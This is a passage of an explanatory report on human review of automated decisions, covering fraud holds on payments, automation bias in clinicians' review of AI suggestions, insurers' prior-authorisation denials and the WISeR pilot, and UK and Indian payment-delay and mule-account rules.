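The average reported UPI fraud in 2024–25 involved about ₹7,760. With the original filter, one in 164 held payments is fraudulent, so if reviewers catch half the frauds they see, each hold saves about ₹24 on average. Five minutes of a reviewer's time might cost ₹20, which leaves only ₹4 to cover the customer's delay. Catching every fraud would double the saving to ₹47, but cutting the filter's false positives to a tenth would raise it to about ₹224, even if reviewers still missed half the frauds. A bank with a limited budget should probably improve its filter first.

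L depends heavily on whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose a photo-storage company uses software to act against accounts it suspects of abuse. 1% of the software's decisions are wrong, a reviewer catches half the mistakes, and each review costs £3, including the cost of the delay.

Wrongly suspending an account might cause its owner £5 of inconvenience before the company restores it. Reviewing suspensions in advance would save an average of 2.5 pence per case, far less than the £3 each review costs. Review would cost more than it saved even if every suspension were wrong. An owner whose account is wrongly deleted may lose years of photos. If that loss is valued at £2,000, each review saves £10 on average, and holding deletions for review saves more than it costs as long as more than 0.3% of them are wrong. The company should let its software suspend accounts immediately and have a person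 review each one before deletion.

L includes harm done before a company reverses a decision, such as a suspended Uber driver's lost income. The company pays for the reviewers, but the customer often bears the loss from a mistake, so a company that looks only at its own budget will hold too few decisions. This is probably the best economic argument for making some holds mandatory.

A long wait can also remove the benefit of a review. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still undo the action without the damage growing, and counts any longer wait as a failure of oversight. In its example, an AI agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager, after which the system cancels them. A single manager who needed five minutes per order and was busy 80% of the time would often miss that deadline. The company would then lose legitimate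 purchases because it had too few managers reviewing orders, even if the manager's judgement was excellent.

### Would enough reviewers make automation pointless?

In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that a company with enough people to review automated decisions faithfully would not need automation, because those people could make the decisions themselves.

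A hold would need as many staff hours as deciding by hand if a person had to review every decision and each review took as long as deciding from scratch. Checking can be quicker, although the saving may be small. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking the AI's draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain errors that the reviewer misses and that take over two hours each to fix. Across 1,000 tasks, the team needs 850 hours instead of 1,000. With slightly slower reviews or more missed errors, the AI would save no time.

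The larger saving comes from holding only some decisions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases the same day and referred the rest to people. Manual processing had taken several days. If each application took an hour by hand, staff would spend about 200 hours on the referred cases from 1,000 applications, instead of 1,000 hours on all of them.

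Guda and colleagues add that the review queue grew with the referral rate rather than with total volume. That is a little too optimistic, because if the system keeps referring one case in five, twice as many applications will still mean twice as many reviews. Their formula for the time to a decision also contains no measured values, so an applicant can't use it to estimate how long a referral takes.

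Clyde's objection to selective review is better: people can't make up for problems the software misses. Clyde's example is social media, where an AI system decides which posts human moderators see. In the UPI calculation, the filter misses 10% of frauds, or about 500 a day. Those payments go through immediately, and hiring more reviewers would not stop any of them.

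## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The staffing calculations assumed that reviewers catch half of the errors in the cases they review. If they catch only 10%, a hold costs just as much but prevents a fifth as much harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) found that policymakers who require human review rarely cite evidence of how well reviewers catch errors.

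### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial American tools: risk scores for criminal defendants, and a score that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation, academic papers, news stories and vendors' manuals, so they are not a random sample.

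Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen rely on an official's discretion to override the algorithm. Seven ask for meaningful human involvement, though none defines it precisely.

Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the policies require. An organisation can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal review. Discretion to override an algorithm helps only if officials know when to use it. London police who checked live facial recognition matches judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often made the opposite mistake and overrode recommendations to release defendants, which put more people in detention. Green thinks oversight rules can do harm, because they make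 a faulty algorithm look safe and let its vendor blame the official who signed off.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after winning approval. A benefits office, for example, would have to show that its caseworkers catch wrongful refusals, not just that they sign every refusal.

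### Are experts better at it?

The best reply to Green is that many experiments tested people who had no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that five of the studies that found automation bias had online gig workers do tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Seven other studies tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Four of those found no automation bias, and three found much weaker evidence of it. Green also concedes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

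An unreliable reviewer can still be worth having. The photo-storage company in the earlier example would save money by reviewing deletions even if its reviewers caught only one error in five.

Newer trials with doctors weaken the first part of this reply. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their other three suggestions were sound, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably closer to 28 points.

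*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
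|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both experiments contained more errors than a hospital would probably tolerate in real software, which should have made the participants more alert. But a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again or order another test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes looked much the same with or without a chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. Nobody planted errors in that trial, though, so it didn't measure how many wrong assessments the doctors would have caught.

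Some errors are invisible in any single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. Someone who reviews one applicant at a time has little chance of noticing that the software rejects too many women, so the employer has to check the totals for all applicants.

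This evidence shows that the catch rate varies greatly with the task and the reviewer, but it doesn't prove that human review is useless. That variation is a good reason to accept Green's demand for evidence, even if his view of reviewers is too pessimistic.

### Does more time help?

A hold is supposed to give reviewers time to think. The experiments suggest that time alone does less than one might hope.

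In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it made the errors larger. A decision to refuse a claim cannot be wrong by a larger or smaller amount, so this result gives little reason to expect a longer review to reduce wrong refusals.

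More time can even backfire. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their own decision and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who had more to lose deliberated longer and tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong. They may have spent the extra time persuading themselves that its answer was right.

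The timing of the wait also matters. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), members of the public, in groups of 30, answered science questions, saw an AI's answer and then decided whether to switch. When participants rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing its next answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. When trust was below 5, they waited ten seconds before the answer appeared, while seeing a message that the AI was thinking. This was meant to stop people from dismissing good advice, but it didn't work.

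The groups were small and the pauses short, but the difference makes sense, because a person can use a pause to check an answer only if the answer is already on the screen. Most of a hold usually passes before the reviewer sees the answer. For example, a payment might wait in a queue for 23 hours and then be reviewed for ten seconds.

### Changing how people review

A stronger measure is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which this and similar steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did. However, three such steps failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's studies, doctors gave their own diagnosis first but still switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was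 high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

People also often find the steps that work best frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Independent judgements use up most of the time the software saves, so an organisation may want to require them only for a random sample or for the most harmful decisions.

A less demanding approach is to warn reviewers about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the suggestions for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than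 the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But if the other models all make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light for a wrong suggestion.

The design of a review form can also make reviewers miss more errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Many review systems probably have this flaw, because a reviewer can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree. Requiring a short reason for both answers would at least make agreeing no easier than disagreeing.

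### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Health insurers have tested human review on a much larger scale. Under prior authorisation, an insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment it hasn't approved in advance. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records, and the patient usually waits for the answer. Insurers in three large US markets denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

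The best-known case of nominal review involved bills for care that patients had already received. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for tests and procedures that were not on its approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

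That is 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the software only checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures and helps it pay doctors faster, and that nobody was refused care because the treatment had already happened. That is a fair answer to the charge that Cigna delayed treatment, but patients could still be billed, and no doctor can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

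California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any software used must take the patient's medical history into account. *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) reports that Washington, Texas and Arizona also forbid denials by AI alone.

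A federal rule now gives insurers in several government programmes 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven calendar days to decide standard ones. A doctor who signed denials as fast as Cigna's doctors did would easily meet both deadlines, but a regulator enforcing SB 1120 could use that speed as evidence that the doctor never considered the patient's history.

Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) reports that insurers using AI for prior authorisation say it supports clinicians' decisions and cuts paperwork. This could well be true. If software approves the obvious requests immediately, patients get treatment sooner and doctors have more time for the doubtful ones. But an insurer could also use the time saved to employ fewer doctors.

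### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. The pilot covers services the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. One private company in each state processes the requests, usually with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

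The companies are supposed to answer within three days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February, Medicare told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records, and Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that they include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. In Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks from request to completion often took four to eight, according to hospitals cited in RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*.

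The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start. Genzeon said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, and the Arizona contractor said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had warned Medicare about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which benefited patients but meant that requests wouldn't actually be checked during that time.

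Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington State, denied more than it approved. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* says that a licensed physician reviews every denial and that "No request is declined by technology alone."

Early figures from Texas suggest that physician review can make a real difference. Medicare Policy Initiative cites a Washington Post report that 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest. That means physicians approved 58% of the requests that failed the first screen (22 of every 38), so they were clearly not just signing refusals. The figures cover one state for a short period, though, and don't show whether the remaining refusals were right. Most of the patients whose requests failed the first screen also waited longer for a treatment that Medicare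 then agreed to cover.

The way Medicare pays the contractors is harder to defend. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment. They earn nothing for a denial overturned on appeal, but a poor quality score reduces their pay by only 5–10%, according to EFF. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. With 1,000 such denials and a perfect score, it makes $100,000. With 1,150 and the full 10% penalty, it makes $103,500. The main deterrent is probably the threat of removal. Medicare can remove a company with a high rate of inaccurate decisions, according to a question-and-answer sheet published by Warren County, New Jersey.

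In the pilot's first six months, patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026). The researchers don't yet know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If some doctors stopped requesting these services, no reviewer saw those cases, and any mistakes among them will not appear in the figures for denials or appeals.

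### What successful appeals prove

Critics of prior authorisation often cite the share of denials that insurers reverse on appeal. Rep. DelBene, a Democrat who wants to repeal WISeR, points to reports by the US health department's inspector general on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). That share was 75% in a 2018 report and 95% in a 2026 report on care after a hospital stay.

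These rates cover only the denials that somebody appealed. The 2018 report also found that patients and doctors appealed about 1% of denials. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 100 appeals and 75 reversals. The rates don't show how many of the other 9,900 denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the overturn rate would overestimate the share of all denials that were wrong. But many patients with a strong case never appeal, because they are too ill or don't know they can.

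A reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, either. In another Medicare programme, for home health care, appeals overturned 51.6% of denied claims in 2024. The most common reason was that the provider sent documents the first reviewer had never seen, according to Home Health Line. Whoever was at fault, a high overturn rate shows that many people had to appeal to get something they were entitled to. But the same insurer may have handled the appeal just as carelessly, so a low rate is not reassuring by itself.

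### How to tell whether a review is real

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, and a very short time is strong evidence that the review was nominal. A long time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the case open during lunch or spent ten minutes finding reasons to agree with the software. An average can also conceal that a few reviews were long and hundreds were instant, so a regulator should ask for the whole distribution.

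The disagreement rate is the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, it is

disagreement rate = error rate × catch rate

Two offices can have the same overturn rate even if reviewers in one miss far more errors. In a hypothetical example, software in each of two benefits offices proposes 10,000 refusals a month, and reviewers overturn 3% of them. In the first office, 4% of the refusals are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of those, so 100 wrongful refusals get through. In the second, 15% are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth, so 1,200 get through. An overturn rate near zero over thousands of cases should still worry a regulator, unless separate evidence shows that the software is almost always right. But requiring a minimum rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning cases at random.

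An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by adding cases with known errors to the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers find, as the trials with doctors did. If they find 50 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The organisation should also count how many correct decisions the reviewers overturn, since a reviewer who rejected everything would find every planted error.

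The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, proposes a ratio that can check this:

ratio = share of the software's own errors missed ÷ share of planted errors missed

If reviewers miss 60% of the software's own errors but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. Such reviewers spot obvious mistakes well but often miss the plausible ones that the software tends to make. To measure the miss rate for the software's own errors, the organisation needs a second team to decide a random sample of cases without first seeing the software's answers because, as Ghanem points out, someone who has read the verdict is no longer an independent check on it.

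## What happened when payment systems tried delays?

A bank usually can't recover money it has sent to a fraudster, whereas an insurer can later approve a treatment it wrongly denied. A payment hold therefore has to stop the fraud before the money leaves. Britain gave its banks more time to hold payments in 2024. India's central bank proposed a compulsory one-hour wait in April 2026 but left it out of the draft rules it published that November.

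### Why an instant payment is hard to undo

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money, as Ms T's supposed landlord did. Passwords and security codes don't protect against it, because the account holder enters them willingly. *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India, reports that most payment fraud in India is now of this kind. Frauds in which a criminal takes over someone's account have become negligible.

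Someone who pays a shop electronically can often dispute the payment and have it reversed, which is called a chargeback. Transfers between personal accounts have no comparable safeguard and arrive almost immediately. In a fraud, the receiving account often belongs to a money mule, a person who knowingly or unknowingly lets fraudsters use their account. The money may have left that account by the time the victim complains.

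Indians reported 260,000 digital payment frauds to the national cybercrime portal in 2021 and 2.8 million in 2025. The total amount involved rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion, but it hardly grew between 2024 and 2025, even though the number of cases rose by 17%. If India had introduced a payment delay at the start of 2025, this levelling-off would have made the delay look successful.

### Britain's optional delay

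UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the business day after they receive the order. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take until the end of the fourth business day, roughly 72 hours longer, to investigate a suspicious payment. According to Financial Conduct Authority guidance, a bank can use the extra time only if it establishes, by the end of the next business day, reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

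Reasonable grounds need an objective factual basis. The bank doesn't have to know that the payment is fraudulent, but speculation is not enough. An unusual payment only justifies asking questions, since even customers with steady habits sometimes do something out of character.

Ms T's deposit would probably not have met this test, since it was only unusual and her answers on the phone were reassuring. The extra time is more useful when the first enquiries raise concerns, for example if the customer seems to be reading from a script.

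A bank that delays a payment must tell the customer by the end of the next business day, give the reason and say what information it needs. There are exceptions, such as when the bank comes to suspect that the customer is part of the fraud. The bank may use the time only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the receiving bank. Banks told the regulator that they had no legal framework or shared platform for sharing information about delayed payments, so the final guidance only encourages them to share it. The draft had said they should.

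The regulator's draft guidance contained a list of fraud types and risk factors, and most people who commented on the list wanted it changed or removed. They worried that banks would feel obliged to delay any payment that matched an item, even though they don't have to. Others wanted to keep the list because it might protect legitimate payments from arbitrary delays. The regulator removed it, which lets banks respond to new scams but means two banks can treat the same payment differently.

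A customer who trusts the fraudster may try another bank, so some respondents wanted to use the delay to talk customers out of paying as well as to gather information. The regulator confirmed that the rules allow banks to discourage customers from sending the money some other way.

Banks also have a financial reason to use the power. Since 7 October 2024, a separate rule has required them to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud, so a bank that lets a suspicious payment through may have to bear part of the loss. Companies can hold too few decisions for review when their customers pay for the mistakes, and the reimbursement rule reduces that problem.

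The power to delay payments covers only sterling payments within the UK, and excludes card payments that the recipient initiates. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out. Companies that let customers pay from their bank account through another firm's app asked for an exemption. They feared that a shop would assume a delayed payment had failed and cancel the order, only for the money to arrive days later. The regulator replied that its guidance could not exempt any type of payment.

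The guidance came out three weeks after the power took effect, too early to include figures on its use. Some respondents wanted compulsory reporting, including on how many delayed payments turned out to be legitimate. The regulator decided to collect data through its ordinary supervision first and consult later on a permanent system. Any fall in losses will be hard to interpret, because the reimbursement requirement began 23 days before the power to delay.

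### India's one-hour pause

The Indian proposal of 9 April 2026 was much broader. If an individual or small business made a payment of ₹10,000 or more to another account, the payer's bank would provisionally debit the money and wait an hour before sending it. The payer could cancel for any reason during that hour. NDTV pointed out that this would give UPI, the instant payment system, a reversal window for the first time.

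The hour was mainly meant to give the customer time to think. Fraudsters use urgency and constant pressure to prevent that, and the central bank hoped a pause would help. If a payment looked unusual, the payer's bank would also explain its suspicion and ask the payer to confirm, but it could not refuse if the payer still wanted to go ahead.

Payments to merchants would have been exempt, because banks and payment companies already vet merchants and customers can dispute those payments. Recurring payments and cheques would also have been exempt. Customers could have skipped the wait for other payments by whitelisting an urgent payment or a trusted payee.

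The paper justifies the ₹10,000 threshold with data from the cybercrime portal. Payments above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Applied to the 2025 totals, those shares imply 1.26 million larger frauds averaging about ₹179,000, and 1.54 million smaller ones averaging about ₹2,200. Exempting the smaller payments would therefore have left out only about 1.5% of the losses.

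*RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (Panda and Kawale, 2026) reported that many bankers thought a little friction could help curb fraud, although they expected to pay for system upgrades and might ask for a threshold of ₹25,000 or more. The paper's figures suggest that ₹25,000 would have been a reasonable compromise. Frauds above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of the money lost, and those between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000 account for only about 6.5%. A ₹25,000 threshold would have excluded only some of the frauds in that smaller group.

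However, these figures describe fraudsters who had no threshold to avoid. Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) raises the possibility that they would split a large payment into smaller ones. Stealing ₹179,000 in payments of less than ₹10,000 would take 18 transfers, which might make even a trusting victim suspicious. With a ₹25,000 threshold, it would take eight. Singapore's banks avoid this problem by adding up all the money that leaves an account within 24 hours, so splitting a payment doesn't help the fraudster.

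### Would an hour have been enough?

An hour's delay helps most when the victim is panicking and would calm down if left alone. It would do less against a "digital arrest", in which a fraudster poses as a police officer and controls the victim for hours or days, often over video. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports that Indians made over 21,900 complaints about such scams between January and August 2026, involving more than ₹6.47 billion. That averages about ₹295,000 per complaint.

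Investment scams are a bigger problem for the proposal. *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026) cites government data showing that these scams caused more than three-quarters of India's cybercrime losses in 2025. Someone who has spent weeks watching fake profits grow is probably not in a hurry and may be just as convinced an hour later. The pause could still have been worthwhile, since the remaining losses come to more than ₹50 billion a year, but its likely effect was much smaller than one might infer from the 98.5% figure.

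Whitelisting was another weakness because, as the central bank acknowledges in its paper, fraudsters might persuade victims to use it. A person who is willing to send ₹200,000 to a stranger will probably also press a button to mark the payment as urgent. The paper's separate plan for a "trusted person" to approve payments by vulnerable customers includes a 24-hour wait to change that person or opt out. A similar wait for new whitelist entries would have partly solved the problem, keeping the exemption for regular payees but denying it to a fraudster who needed the money that afternoon. Customers who needed to pay someone new in a real emergency would have had to wait the hour.

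In *Don’t Build Speed Bumps on India’s Digital Expressway*, Bansal (2026), a former head of the central bank's innovation hub, objected to the whole approach, arguing that delays treat a symptom and that the real problem is mule accounts and banks' weak identity checks. The criticism is partly fair, because a fraudster needs an account to receive money stolen by bank transfer. But better identity checks won't quickly remove existing mule accounts, and some of these belong to real people who passed every check and were later deceived or paid to help.

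### Approval by a trusted person

Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that the draft rules of 23 November 2026 contain no one-hour delay. The central bank also dropped a plan to limit some accounts to receiving ₹2.5 million a year. The limit would have applied to accounts if their bank had no proof that they needed more. The bank would have frozen any money above the limit and returned it after 30 days unless the customer showed that the payment was genuine.

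MK's *RBI draft* reports that the central bank was acting on public feedback to the April paper. That explains the draft in general but not why this measure disappeared. Opposition from banks seems an unlikely reason, since Angel One's *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026) also describes them as largely supportive. Other drawbacks listed in the April paper may have mattered more: the cost of changing payment systems, confusion among customers used to instant transfers, and a conflict with the basic idea of an instant payment.

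The trusted-person plan remains, but in a weaker form. The April version would have required a trusted person's approval for transfers above ₹50,000 by people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, unless they opted out. Now any customer can choose to name an adult who must approve transfers above an amount the customer sets. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), the bank cancels the transfer if that person hasn't approved it within an hour.

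This could protect some people better than the original pause. The trusted person hasn't been talking to the fraudster, so giving them an hour to review the payment may help more than giving the victim an hour to reconsider. If they are asleep or suspicious, the money stays where it is. But customers have to sign up before a fraudster contacts them, and those who believe they would never fall for a scam have little reason to do so. Changing the plan from opt-out to opt-in may therefore reduce its coverage more than any of its formal exemptions does.

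It also excludes UPI, although this may make little difference to the amount of money covered. The finance ministry counted just under ₹10 billion of UPI fraud in 2024–25, while the cybercrime portal recorded ₹228 billion of digital payment fraud in 2024. The two counts come from different reporting systems and cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that UPI accounts for a large share of the cases and only about 4% of the money. Fraudsters might start asking for UPI payments if other transfers became harder.

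The rest of the draft also relies on the customer to act. Customers could set their own payment limits, turn off individual payment channels or use a "stop switch" that blocks all new payments they might be tricked into making. These tools help someone who suspects a scam, but most victims of authorised push payment fraud don't suspect one until the money has gone. The central bank has invited comments until 14 December and proposes to apply most of the rules from 1 July 2027. From January 2027, a broader definition of bank negligence would also cover failure to apply a customer's limits.

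### Freezing suspected mule accounts

Four days after dropping the pause, the central bank issued final rules on a different kind of hold, which applies to the account that receives the money. On 4 August 2026, the Supreme Court had ordered it to set a standard procedure for these temporary holds (EconoTimes, *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions*, 2026). The procedure takes effect on 1 July 2027, but banks can adopt it earlier.

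A bank's software looks for signs that an account is receiving or passing on the proceeds of fraud. If the bank considers an account or transaction highly suspicious, it can stop the money from leaving, with approval from a sufficiently senior employee. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) adds that the bank must notify the customer promptly, and no later than the end of the next working day if it has no phone number or email address for them. The bank must also keep a record of its reasons for five years.

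The customer then has seven days to explain the transaction, and the bank has seven days from receiving the explanation to decide what to do. If the bank wants to continue the hold, or hears nothing from the customer, it must report the case to the police. The bank must lift the hold on the 31st day if it has received no valid legal direction to continue and its own closer checks on the account are satisfactory. If the 30 days run from the start of the hold, and the customer and the bank each take their full week, the police have about 16 days to act.

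These limits are tighter than those in the September draft, which allowed 20 days for an explanation, 10 for a decision and 60 for the whole hold. The change helps a shopkeeper who has unknowingly accepted stolen money, although a month is still a long time to go without the money. Both versions discourage banks from freezing an entire account when they could hold only the suspicious amount.

A hold on the receiving account doesn't depend on the victim having doubts, so it can work against an investment scam, where a pause for the payer probably wouldn't. But if the senior employee takes two hours to approve the hold, the money may already be in another bank.

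Gupta notes that small co-operative banks have the same duties as large banks but can't run a fraud desk around the clock, and warns that they may comply only formally. The number of suspected accounts supports this concern, since banks and the authorities had shared 3.29 million mule accounts on a national register by June 2026. A small bank with too few reviewers can either leave suspicious money alone or freeze it because the software flagged it and obtain a nominal approval. The second choice is riskier for innocent customers, who would lose access to their money without anyone having really reviewed the case.

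### Cooling-off periods and ten-second transfers

Other countries mostly delay payments at moments of higher risk. According to the RBI, Singapore has a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain actions, such as setting up digital banking on a new device or starting a first transfer to a new payee. The bank can suspend or limit outgoing payments during that time. This can stop a thief who has just taken over an account, or give a victim time to reconsider paying a stranger. Sweden's banking association announced a package in May 2024 with cooling-off periods and extra confirmation for new payees, and left the details to each bank. Some Australian banks offer a digital lock similar to India's proposed stop switch.

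A 2024 EU regulation requires banks in the euro area to deliver instant euro transfers within ten seconds, at any time of day. Banks have been required to receive these transfers since January 2025 and to send them since October 2025. Ten seconds is too short to phone a customer, so the main safeguard comes before the transfer begins. The bank checks whether the payee's name matches the account number and warns the customer if it doesn't. This check would not have helped Ms T if her landlord had used their own name.

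A bank in the EU can still refuse a suspicious payment order if the law or its contract with the customer allows this. For an instant transfer, software has to accept or refuse the order instead of holding it. A legitimate customer who is wrongly refused has to at least try again, and if a fraudulent payment gets through, the money is gone. Banks also check their customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, so that they don't need to stop individual instant transfers to do this.

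### Time for the bank or time for the customer

These schemes give the waiting time to different people, which affects both the cost and the kinds of fraud they can stop.

| Scheme | Who uses the time | Longest wait | Who can avoid the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: suspicious payments | The bank | End of the fourth business day | The bank, by not using the power |
| Singapore: large outflows | The customer | 24 hours | The customer, by verifying an urgent payment |
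| India: April proposal | The customer, sometimes with a warning from the bank | One hour | The customer, by whitelisting |
| India: November draft | A trusted person | One hour | The customer, by not signing up |
| India: suspected mule accounts | The bank, then the police | Normally 30 days | The bank, by not placing a hold |

A pause for the customer needs no reviewers, so a country can apply it to millions of payments a day. But it mostly delays people making legitimate payments, and it leaves the decision with the person the fraudster has deceived. A bank review costs much more per payment, but the reviewer may know that the receiving account opened last week or that other customers have complained about it.

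Banks could use the pause to tell the customer what they know about the recipient's account. "This account is three weeks old and has received money from 40 strangers" is more likely to change someone's mind than a general warning about scams. India's April plan would have let banks share some of their suspicions with customers. The country's central bank is also working on a platform that would give the sending bank a risk score for each recipient before the money moves.

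The effect of any of these schemes is easy to measure badly. The British regulator expects banks to record the length of each delay, the grounds for suspicion and whether they eventually completed the payment. A bank that counted every completed payment as a false positive would include Ms T's. Suppose a bank delays 1,000 payments and completes 900. If customers later report 30 of those as fraud, the bank let at least 30 scams through, and at most 870 of the completed payments were legitimate. The other 100 may include legitimate payments that customers gave up on, so the bank could have wrongly delayed more than 870.

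Total fraud losses are no better a measure, because they also change with fraudsters' methods and other rules. A customer pause would be unusually easy to test properly, since software can apply it to some people and not others. A central bank could introduce it for a random half of customers, then compare how much each group lost to fraud and how many legitimate payments were delayed. India has about 1.26 million reported frauds a year above the April threshold, so even a three-month trial would probably include around 300,000 of them.

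## What happens when the time limit passes before the review is finished?

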